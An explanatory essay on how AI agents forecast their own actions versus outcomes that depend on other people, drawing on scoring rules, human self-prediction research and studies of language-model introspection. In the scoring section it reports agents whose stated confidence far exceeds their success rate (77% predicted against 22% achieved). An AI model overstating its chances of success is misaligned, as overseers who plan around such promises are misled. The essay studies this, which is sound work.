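# Predicting one's own actions and predicting outcomes that depend on other decision makers

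## What is the difference between an agent's own step and an outcome that others decide?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a code editor, a browser or email. People give agents tasks such as fixing a bug, filing an application or organising a party. While working, an agent makes forecasts, occasionally as stated probabilities but more often in passing. For example, it may write that it will send an application today and that the office will approve it. Sending the application is the agent's own step, an action it can take with its current tools without anyone else's decision. Approval is an outcome that depends on others, because another person, organisation or agent has to choose it.

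Both remarks are worded with equal confidence, and the overseer (whoever delegates the work, supervises it or decides how far to rely on it) has to plan around both. But they may not deserve equal trust. To find out, we can draw on research into language models' self-knowledge, experiments with several decision makers, and the much older practice of scoring weather forecasts.

### Four forecasts about one booking

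Suppose a company asks an agent to book a hall for a staff party. Before it starts, the agent could forecast four different things:

- what it will choose: which hall it will approach first, and whether it will offer a deposit. A model's forecast of its own later answer, choice or action is a self-prediction.
- whether its actions will work: the email goes out, the booking form takes the date, the payment clears.
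- how long the job will take.
- how other people will respond: whether the hall's manager agrees, whether the finance office accepts the price, whether the guests turn up.

An agent's own steps include its choices and whether its actions succeed, while other people decide how they respond. Duration can depend on both. For example, a booking may take ten minutes of form-filling and then four days of waiting for a reply.

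An event in San Francisco in June 2026 illustrates the difference between an agent's own step and an outcome that others decide. It was organised by some of the agents in the AI Village, a public project run by AI Digest in which a group of agents pursue shared goals with their own computers. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, a human organiser offered two venues, the agents unanimously chose one, and the organiser signed the rental agreement. The venue was settled within a day. More than 70 people then signed up online, and 15 came. Konsel-Taylor (2026), in *AI can plan your dream event*, correctly observes that agents can now book a venue and move money in seconds, but this describes only the agent's own steps, not how many people attend.

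An action can also fail without anyone deciding against it. Konsel-Taylor cites a survey in which AI recommendations had directed one in six of the travellers who used them to a place or activity that did not exist. An agent that tries to book such a place has wrongly predicted that its action will work. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of forecast into feasibility, meaning whether the task and its environment permit a proper completion at all, and realised success, which also depends on the agent's skill. For example, recovering eleven records is infeasible if only five ever existed, but an agent can also fail at a feasible recovery through errors in execution.

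### Control comes in degrees

The distinction between an agent's own steps and other people's decisions is useful but not sharp. An agent has almost complete control over drafting a request in its own editor, but sending it depends on a mail server. Booking the hall through an instant-booking page depends on the hall's owner, but the owner has already offered the date to anyone who pays, so the booking is almost like the agent's own step. Submitting a form that a manager reads on Monday morning takes the same clicks, but the manager still has to decide. The agent has even less control over whether guests attend, since each of them can decide on the night.

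An agent can also influence decisions it doesn't control. It can write early, offer a deposit or propose three dates instead of one, each of which changes the odds of a yes without determining the answer. It can also approach more halls. If each of three managers would accept with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. The agent can therefore be fairly confident that some hall will accept, even though it can't be as confident about any particular one. The agents in an earlier AI Village event made little use of this approach. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that three agents sent eight emails to venues over 26 days.

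Even an agent's own steps depend on other people not stopping it. Claude Fable 5, one of the agents that prepared the 2026 event, missed the evening because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US export control directive. Whenever an agent forecasts its own step, it implicitly assumes that somebody will keep it running with the tools it has now.

In *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, Zhang, Yue and He (2026) trace the uncertainty that remains even with complete information to randomness in physical or computational processes, changes in the system's own structure while it runs, and interaction with humans, organisations and other agents, whose behaviour they call "strategic and uncontrollable". "Uncontrollable" seems too strong for bookings, because a deposit can do a lot to influence the other party. "Strategic" fits better, because the other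 party reacts to what the agent does. Some of what an agent doesn't know about a hall's manager is also ordinary missing information that it can get by asking, such as whether the hall ever hosts parties on Sundays.

### How other people's choices enter the probability

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, give the dependence on others an exact form. Write H for the record of what has happened so far, a for the agent's own action, b for one possible combination of everybody else's actions, and O for the outcome. Then

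P(O | H, a) = Σ P(b | H, a) × P(O | H, a, b), summed over every possible b.

The probability of the outcome is a sum over everything the others might do. Each term is the probability that they do it multiplied by the probability of the outcome given everyone's actions. Suppose the manager accepts with probability 0.6, proposes another date with probability 0.3 and never replies with probability 0.1. If the party gets the hall with probability 0.95 after an acceptance, 0.4 after a counter-proposal and 0 after no reply, the total is 0.57 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.69.

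Estimating the factor P(O | H, a, b) requires knowledge of how the world works once everyone has acted, such as whether an accepted booking will go through at payment, while estimating P(b | H, a) requires knowledge of the people involved. When the agent is the only decision maker, as in a simulated web shop, there is no b to sum over, so the second factor drops out. Ni and colleagues note that earlier work on language models as predictors of consequences mainly used such environments. They separate the two factors by giving models the other actors' moves, or withholding them, in the board game Diplomacy and on the betting market Polymarket.

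P(b | H, a) depends on a because other people respond to what the agent does, and sometimes to the fact that an agent is doing it. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) describes British restaurants struggling with automated reservation requests around the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal agent. InternetUA's *У Британії ШІ-боти телефонують у ресторани та бронюють столики* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Guardian, adds that the booking platform Resy has banned bots, and that a London restaurateur who realised an AI was on the line told it never to ring again. An agent that estimates its chances of getting a table from how restaurants treat human callers would get P(b | H, a) wrong in these cases, even if it places calls well.

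Most errands have several steps, and the probabilities compound. Suppose the booking takes four steps of the agent's own (choosing a hall, sending the request, completing the form and paying the deposit), each with a 0.97 chance of going right. It also needs a yes from the manager, with probability 0.6, and a yes from the finance office, with probability 0.5. For simplicity, anything other than a yes now ends the attempt. If all six events are independent, the agent's own steps all succeed with probability 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885, and the whole booking succeeds with probability 0.885 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.27. An agent that is exactly right about its own steps but assumes 0.9 for each approval expects 0.885 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.72, an error of 0.45 that comes entirely from overestimating the two approvals.

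These numbers are invented, and two of the assumptions behind them matter. The first is that the manager and the finance office decide independently. The finance office may be more likely to approve if the manager has quoted a low price, or both may reject the same date. With individual probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the chance that both agree could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, which puts the chance of completing the whole booking between about 0.09 and 0.44. The second assumption is that the agent has only a few steps of its own. Twenty steps at 0.97 all succeed only about 54% of the time, so on a long task the agent's own steps can make the plan fail even if everyone else agrees.

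### Scoring the forecasts

To say that an agent forecasts one thing "better" than another takes a measure, and there are several, which can disagree.

A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events forecast at about 0.80 should happen about 80% of the time (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*). Overconfidence here means stating probabilities of success that are higher than the observed success rate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in similar cases.

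The meteorologist Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For a yes-or-no event, the usual form today is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 that the manager will accept scores 0.01 if the manager accepts and 0.81 if the manager refuses. Forecasters average the score over many cases.

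Imagine ten halls, five with empty diaries and five with busy ones. Four of the empty halls and one of the busy halls accept a booking request, so the base rate is 0.5. Ana knows only the base rate and says 0.5 every time. Ben says 0.8 for the empty halls and 0.2 for the busy ones. Cleo distinguishes the two groups as Ben does, but she is too optimistic and says 0.95 and 0.65. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes, so it is 0.25 for all three forecasters.

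| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone choose a hall. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) shows that this can happen with any forecast that never varies from the base rate. Cleo ranks the halls exactly as well as Ben but still scores worse than Ana. Her numbers can be used as they stand to decide which hall to ring first, but not to decide whether to tell eighty people to keep the evening free.

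Real agents show Cleo's pattern too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' self-reported confidence was useful for ranking cases, but it consistently exceeded the observed success rate and needed recalibration before anyone could treat it as a probability. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that some agents that succeed 22% of the time predict a 77% success rate.

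Studies often report discrimination as AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn success received a higher forecast than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. Ana gets 0.5, and Ben and Cleo both get 0.8. The Brier score, which Chen and colleagues list as a measure of calibration, also improves when discrimination does. Calibration is hard to measure on small samples. Dimitriadis and colleagues showed this with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, a sample not much smaller than those in many experiments on agents. Sorting the forecasts into 9, 10 or 11 bins gave drastically different pictures of how well calibrated they were.

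### Harder to predict is not the same as badly calibrated

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain, this means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they actually believe. The algebra is short. If the event has true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

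q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

An honest forecaster with good judgement can reduce (p − q)² to zero, but not q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. This second term is about 0.03 for an agent's own step that works with probability 0.97, and 0.24 for a manager who accepts with probability 0.6. A forecaster who knew both probabilities would be perfectly calibrated on both events but would still score about eight times worse on the manager's decision.

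The same holds for choices that people have made but not disclosed. In the earlier example of the manager with three possible replies, an ideal forecaster who has not seen the reply gives a probability of 0.69 and expects a score of about 0.21. After seeing the reply, the forecaster gives 0.95, 0.4 or 0, depending on what it was, and the expected score improves to about 0.10. The forecaster's judgement is the same in both cases. People are not always harder to predict than machines, since a manager who accepts every paying customer is easier to predict than a payment page that crashes one time in five. But a worse raw score on other people's decisions is not, by itself, evidence of a flaw in the agent.

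One claim to test is that agents forecast their own steps more accurately than outcomes that others decide. Another is that their forecasts of their own steps are better calibrated. The first could be true and the second false. Suppose an agent gives its own steps a 0.97 chance of success when 80% succeed, and gives managers a 0.6 chance of accepting when 60% accept. Its expected Brier score is about 0.19 on its own steps and 0.24 on the managers, so it is more accurate about itself, but only its forecasts about itself are miscalibrated. Calibration probably matters more to anyone weighing an agent's promises, since a listener who hears a well-calibrated 0.6 knows to keep a second hall in reserve. A direct test would collect stated probabilities of both kinds from the same agent on the same tasks. Few studies do this, and most results cover only one half of the comparison.

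## Do people predict their own actions better than what others decide?

Psychologists have for decades asked people to forecast their own behaviour and other people's, using two experimental designs that are easy to confuse. In the first, the same people forecast both, and the experimenter compares the errors. In the second, the person who will act and an onlooker both forecast what that person will do. The second design tests for privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that an equally informed outsider lacks. It doesn't show whether one's own actions are easier to forecast than other people's decisions.

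### Overconfidence about oneself and about a peer

In *Self-Prediction* (1986), Osberg and Shrauger examined when people predict their own behavior accurately, partly by sorting the information people draw on. Buehler, Griffin and Ross used similar categories in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994): plans, foreseeable problems, past successes and failures, other people's experience, one's own disposition and the deadline. Much of the later research is about which of these kinds of information people rely on and which they ignore.

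Lee Ross and his colleagues published two papers on overconfidence in 1990. In the first, Vallone, Griffin, Lin and Ross had people forecast their own future actions and outcomes. In the second, *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, Dunning, Griffin and colleagues had people predict how a particular peer would respond to hypothetical dilemmas, staged laboratory situations and everyday situations. For each question, forecasters chose between two possible responses and gave the probability that they were right. Some lived with the peer and others had interviewed the peer beforehand, but accuracy fell well short of confidence in every case. To check that people meant the probabilities they gave, the researchers let them choose between betting on their prediction and on a simple game of chance.

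Dunning and colleagues found that forecasters were most likely to be overconfident when they went against the base rate. These predictions were often wrong, and forecasters' confidence didn't fall to match. For example, if nine students in ten would return a lost wallet, someone needs very good evidence to predict that a particular roommate would keep it.

In *Overconfidence*, a chapter of a textbook on judgment, Plous reports that people were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 per cent across the more than 10,000 judgments in the two papers. Plous gives a single range for forecasts about oneself and about others, so the two could differ slightly, but people are clearly overconfident about both.

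### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler and colleagues tested it in five studies. In the first, they asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they expected to submit it. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days, but the 33 who finished before data collection ended took an average of 55.5. When asked for a date that assumed everything would go as badly as it could, the students gave an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half met even that prediction.

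Yet the students who expected to take longer tended to do so, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Like Cleo's forecasts about the halls, their predictions were mostly in the right order even though the predicted values were off.

Two further studies collected probabilities as well as dates, which allows a direct check on calibration. Students were on average 74% certain of finishing a piece of coursework by the time they had predicted, and 37% did. For tasks such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, they were 70% certain, and about 43% finished in time. A later group, with school projects planned for the next two weeks, was 84% certain, and 44% finished in time. Of the 62 students in the earlier study who had a deadline set by someone else, 81% met it, but only 39% finished by the time they had predicted.

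Buehler and colleagues recorded one group of students thinking aloud as they chose these dates. On average, 71% of a student's remarks described how the work would go, 7% referred to past experience and 3% mentioned problems that might come up.

A fourth study tested whether people predict more accurately when they consider their own record. It used 123 students and a one-hour computer tutorial, and the computer logged when each student finished. Students given no prompt predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how they had done on similar assignments, but still predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described a plausible way that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

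Linking past experience to the forecast therefore removed the bias, but it didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Some students became too pessimistic, which balanced those who were still too optimistic, and the average miss was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 without the prompt. It is also unclear which part of the prompt removed the bias. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that imagining a less optimistic story might have had the same effect, even with no reference to the past.

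In the last study, 123 observers each predicted when one of the unprompted students would finish. They saw the student's own prediction and either the student's thoughts, past record or both. Observers overestimated the completion times, expecting 8.5 days on average when the true figure was 6.8, whereas the students had underestimated their own. Observers were off by an average of 2.7 days and students by 1.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. Observers paid much more attention to past performance (48% mentioned it, compared with 2% of students), but the record was misleading because the students finished the tutorial earlier than they said they usually finished such work.

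### Intentions and control

Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, studied why people expect too much of themselves. They stopped shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project and asked how likely they were to finish within 30 days. Among the 130 shoppers they later reached, the average forecast was 92%, but 75% had finished. They also telephoned residents of Waterloo Region in Canada about a household project or leisure activity that each hoped to complete within three months but hadn't started. The average forecast was 67%, but 31% of the 266 respondents had completed it.

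Participants who had just rated the likely obstacles and competing demands were no less optimistic than those who hadn't, which suggests that the optimism doesn't come from failing to think about what might get in the way. People don't seem to underrate the obstacles either, since the telephone respondents rated them about the same afterwards (6.0 out of 10) as they had in advance (5.8).

People still put too much weight on how strongly they intended to act. Shoppers who gave their intention the highest rating forecast a 97% chance of finishing, and 79% finished. The others forecast 73%, and 63% finished. The difference between 79% and 63% could be chance, because few shoppers gave a lower rating, but the telephone survey showed the same pattern more clearly.

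Intentions affect behaviour, but less than people assume. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. The size of the effect depended on several conceptual factors, the methods used and the kind of intervention.

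Poon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Koehler and Poon that shows how the link can fail. People forecast whether they would take part in an online survey for a student's research project. Telling them that their help was crucial, rather than merely useful, strengthened their intentions and raised their forecasts but had relatively little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey opened hardly changed the forecasts but substantially raised participation. People seem to have assumed that they would remember to take part if they intended to.

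Being in control may also make people more confident than they should be. In *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, Koehler and Harvey (1997) asked some volunteers to try to bring a variable into a target range, and asked others to judge those attempts. The people making the attempts were more confident than the observers, and both were generally overconfident. When the task was instead to name a country from its outline and a few statistics, the observers were more confident. People gave their own answers a 38% chance of being right, observers gave the same answers a 50% chance, and 32% were correct.

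Koehler and Harvey suggest that people who think up an answer still remember the alternatives they rejected, which keeps their confidence down. But people choosing an action pick the one they believe in most, and an observer with different beliefs will rate it lower. If that is right, the extra confidence in the control task needn't come from a feeling of control.

### The same behaviour, forecast by oneself and by others

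*The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reviews experiments in which people predicted how they and their peers would behave, and researchers then checked what happened.

| Behaviour | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Buying a flower for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
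| Helping to pick up a spilled jigsaw, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping to pick up a spilled jigsaw, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

In every row, people's forecasts for their peers were more accurate than their forecasts for themselves. Forecasts for peers were too high by 3 to 27 percentage points, and forecasts for oneself by 23 to 67. People also recognised that being in a group would make others less likely to help, but expected it to have no effect on themselves.

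This is strong evidence against the idea that people are better calibrated about themselves, but it has limits. The table covers only behaviours that people like to think they would do, which probably inflates their forecasts for themselves. Most of the forecasts for peers are also about groups, and it is much easier to estimate that six people in ten will cooperate than to say which six. Similarly, a booking agent might know how often hall managers accept without knowing whether a particular manager will. In the 1990 studies, which asked about particular individuals, people were overconfident about others too.

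People who overestimate themselves may be little or no better than outsiders at predicting what they will do. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts correlated 0.51 with whether they voted, and forecasts by peers who had five pieces of information about them correlated 0.48. *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* (Helzer and Dunning, 2012) found that self-predictions and peer predictions correlated equally with outcomes, but that self-predictions were too optimistic. Peers predicted students' exam scores more accurately than the students did because the peers gave more weight to past achievement and less to the score the student was aiming for.

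Later work on exam forecasts supports this. *Unskilled and unaware in the classroom* found that the grades students wanted predicted the errors in the grades they expected. A related meta-analysis of how well people's views of their own ability match their performance found an average correlation of about 0.29, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. That is low, though general self-ratings are not quite the same as forecasts of a particular action.

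Dunning notes that people have better access to their own doubts and anxieties than onlookers do, who rarely see them. IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, describes research on runners who wrongly expected to do worse than average. These runners predicted their own times fairly accurately and were wrong mainly because they overestimated how well the others would do.

### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

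None of this covers the situation that matters most for an agent's promises, where someone works towards a result that another person has to grant, as in litigation. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked lawyers in 44 US states to pick a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, name the minimum result that would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving at least that result. The researchers later followed up on 481 of the cases. On average, the lawyers had forecast a 64% chance of reaching their goal, and they reached it in 57% of the cases.

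The gap between forecast and actual success rates varied a lot by role. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs forecast a 65% chance of success and succeeded in 52% of cases, while those for civil defendants also forecast 65% and succeeded in 63%. Prosecutors and criminal defence lawyers were each too optimistic by about six percentage points.

The lawyers also did poorly at telling strong cases from weak ones, which the average doesn't show. The 65 who put their chance of success at 45% or less predicted 27% on average, but 48% of them succeeded. For the other 416, the published figures imply an average forecast of about 70% and a success rate of about 58%. This second group was therefore about 43 percentage points more confident than the first but succeeded only about 10 points more often.

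The researchers asked 212 of the lawyers to think of reasons they might fail before giving a probability. Their average forecast was 64.3%, the same as the other lawyers'. Among all the lawyers who gave reasons, about a quarter of the first reasons concerned the judge or jury, and many others concerned witnesses or the client. Only 3% concerned the skill or preparation of the lawyers on either side. The lawyers could see how much depended on other people, but thinking about it didn't lower their forecasts, much as listing obstacles hadn't made the hardware-store shoppers less optimistic.

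Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as less experienced ones. They may not have learned from their mistakes partly because they didn't notice them. When asked afterwards, 66% of the lawyers said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57% had. Plous reports that weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. But Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, found that competitive bridge players kept overestimating their results even though they received accurate feedback after every session.

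The lawyers partly controlled how these cases ended. About 59% ended in a settlement, which needs the agreement of both sides, and only 31% went to trial. A lawyer who badly wanted to report a success could have accepted a weaker offer that still met the minimum goal. The study also lost many of the 859 lawyers who gave forecasts, because their cases were still waiting for trial when it ended. The 57% is therefore not a clean measure of how often judges, juries and opponents gave the lawyers what they wanted.

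### Accuracy and calibration compared

These results make a rough comparison possible between forecasts of one's own actions and forecasts of outcomes that depend on others.

| What people forecast | Average stated chance | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing coursework by the time they had named (Buehler and colleagues) | 74% | 37% |
| Finishing a home project within 30 days, with supplies already bought (Poon and colleagues) | 92% | 75% |
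| Finishing a project or leisure activity within three months, not yet started (Poon and colleagues) | 67% | 31% |
| Reaching the minimum goal in a legal case (Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues) | 64% | 57% |

The human data don't show that people are better calibrated about their own actions. If anything, they suggest the opposite, since the lawyers were off by 7 points and everyone else in the table by at least 17. The lawyers were professionals forecasting one case each, so this doesn't show that people in general are better calibrated about court cases than about their own actions. But Dunning's experiments, in which people forecast both themselves and their peers, show the same direction of error.

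Accuracy is harder to compare, but we can estimate Brier scores. The average score is the squared gap between the mean forecast and the success rate, plus the variances of the forecasts and the outcomes, minus twice their covariance. The hardware-store shoppers scored about 0.19, the same as if they had all said 75%. The telephone respondents scored about 0.35, considerably worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The lawyers' score depends on the correlation between their forecasts and their results. If it was between 0 and 0.3, they scored between 0.23 and 0.29, which is between the scores of the two groups that forecast their own projects.

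The evidence only partly supports the claim that people predict their own actions more accurately than what others decide. The claim seems to hold when people will act soon and have already prepared, but not for plans they have yet to start. Most of the participants' own actions in these studies also took days or months, with plenty of time for interruptions, so they were more like long plans than quick tasks such as sending an email. Even people who had prepared were overconfident. Of the 87 shoppers who had bought their supplies, put their chances of finishing at 100% and could be reached a month later, 13 had not finished.

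## Can a language model predict its own choices?

Comparing an actor's forecasts with an onlooker's is easier when the actor is a language model, because researchers can ask it the same question as often as they like and show the onlooker tens of thousands of its earlier answers. A student predicting when they will finish their only thesis has no comparable record. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used these advantages in *Looking Inward* to design a test of self-prediction that many later studies borrow or criticise.

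### The standard test

Take two models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, and suppose we want to know whether Llama can predict itself. The test has five steps.

1. Researchers run Llama on many short prompts and record some property of each answer. For example, if the prompt is to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6, the property might be whether Llama's next number is even.
2. They train Llama on questions of the form "Suppose you were asked this. Would your answer be even or odd?", with the recorded property as the correct reply.
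3. They train GPT-4o on the same kind of questions and replies, so that it learns about Llama from an equally good record.
4. They give both models new kinds of prompt and ask what Llama's answer would be like. Neither model may write out any reasoning first.
5. They run Llama on each new prompt in a separate conversation, where it can't see its own forecast, and score both models against what it does.

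The questions are about a property of the model's answer because, if they were about the answer itself, the model could ignore the word "suppose" and just respond to the prompt.

GPT-4o serves as a comparison because a model can predict itself correctly without any special self-knowledge. If Llama picks an even number 80% of the time, anyone who has noticed can predict "even" every time and be right 80% of the time. A capable model can also work out how any sensible model would answer an easy question. GPT-4o can do both. If Llama still predicts itself better than GPT-4o does, that suggests Llama is using information that isn't in the record of its past behavior, which would be privileged access. Binder and colleagues also had Llama predict GPT-4o, so that a difference in general ability couldn't explain the result.

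### Short answers and long ones

Before training, models predicted their own behaviour little better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. After the same training, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with only 31.8% accuracy despite being the stronger model. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly helped after the first 10,000. The older GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting itself (0.8 percentage points).

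Training also improved calibration. Suppose a model, asked to name an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfectly calibrated forecast would give a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On a task like this, the average gap between Llama's forecasts and its actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points, whereas training on another model's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3. The improvement is surprising because the training examples included only the most likely answer, not how likely it was. On other properties Llama improved less.

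In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't retrain it on questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

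Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out internally what they would answer and then identifying the property they were asked to predict. Perhaps a model can work out one word before it starts writing but not a whole review, which would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. They couldn't beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their own response.

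The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give way under pressure. Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, while GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5% of the time. For a booking agent, predicting whether it will give way is probably more useful than predicting the second letter of its answer, since a hall's manager may well push back on its first offer.

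### Is a model just very similar to itself?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that the models in Binder and colleagues' test might predict themselves well without introspecting. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so similarity may explain why it predicts itself better than another model does. In the same way, if an identical twin who grew up with you predicts you as accurately as you do, your advantage over a stranger may come from your shared upbringing rather than from looking inward.

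To control for similarity, the researchers tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. In one experiment, they gave each model pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical and measured how much more probable the model found one sentence than the other, which reflects what it would tend to write. They then asked the model directly which sentence was better. If models have privileged access, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a near-twin's probabilities.

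Song and colleagues found that models that were more alike predicted each other better, but once they accounted for this, a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result, including on strings of random words where no answer was correct.

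The objection falls short of a refutation because Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at it before training. The two studies also tested different things, since the probability of a sentence isn't quite a choice. But the objection shows that it isn't enough for a model to predict itself better than a dissimilar model does. A stronger test would train a nearly identical model on the target's behaviour and see whether the target still predicts itself more accurately.

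In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to their access to the abstractions they have learned. But he doesn't think these results show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes anything.

A model doesn't always predict its own behaviour better than a dissimilar model does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the standard test to two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using claims about how a change to the prompt would affect the answer. Training made each model considerably better at predicting itself, but the other model did just as well after training on the same data. Similarity alone should have given each model some advantage in predicting itself, so the record of past behaviour seems to have contained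 nearly everything either model could use.

### Guessing one's own temperature

A language model's temperature controls how random its choice of words is. Comşa and Shanahan reported a case in which a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, suspected that the model was inferring the temperature from the sentence alone. They asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

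They then compared three conditions:

- **Self-reflection:** a model writes a sentence and judges its own temperature in the same reply.
- **Within-model prediction:** the same model, in a new conversation, judges the temperature from the prompt and the sentence.
- **Across-model prediction:** a different model judges from the same prompt and sentence.

Accuracy was no better than chance, and self-reflection did no better than across-model prediction.

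Temperature is a setting, not a choice, so this is little evidence of whether an agent can forecast which hall it will email. The study's definition of introspection matters more. It counts a process as introspection only if it reveals a model's internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less. By this definition, a model that forecasts its answer by silently working it out may not be introspecting, since an outsider could learn the same thing by running the model.

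### Accuracy, advantage and self-observation

Researchers debate three different claims: that a model forecasts its own choices accurately, that it does so better than an equally informed outsider, and, most ambitiously, that it does so by observing its own processing. Someone who orders the same lunch every day can accurately forecast tomorrow's order, but so can the waiter, and neither needs insight into the customer's mind.

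*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how accurately models predict their own choices and on their advantage over outsiders. The researchers gave ten models, with no special training, the Introspect-Bench tasks. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word near the start of its answer before writing it, and the models got between 38% and 60% right. In another, a model read an ethical dilemma and estimated, without reasoning, the probability it would give each option after reasoning step by step. The researchers kept 196 dilemmas on which other models had strongly disagreed, so that a model couldn't succeed by giving the conventional answer. In the other tasks, a model had to recognise which prompt had produced a text, or guess a word from clues it had written, rather than forecast its choices.

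Overall, models scored higher at predicting themselves than other models did at predicting them (p = 0.021). This is a weaker test of privileged access than the standard one, because the other models had no record of the target model's behaviour to learn from. Naphade and colleagues also didn't control for similarity between models.

Their result for GPT-5.2 is more relevant to agents, which usually reason before they act. On the dilemmas, its forecast of the answer it would give after reasoning was much closer to that answer than its immediate answer was. So GPT-5.2 could to some extent predict how reasoning would change its answer. The forecast may have relied on general information about how reasoning tends to shift language models' answers, but it would still be useful.

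In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in the strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that the model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means that the model must represent something about its own representations, not merely use them. For example, a model that labels a film review as positive relies on its internal states, but nobody concludes that it is inspecting them.

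Singh and colleagues then re-examined experiments that had seemed to show introspection. In one, models had learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well. In another, models had predicted how strongly they would favor a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a text that contradicted it. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models.

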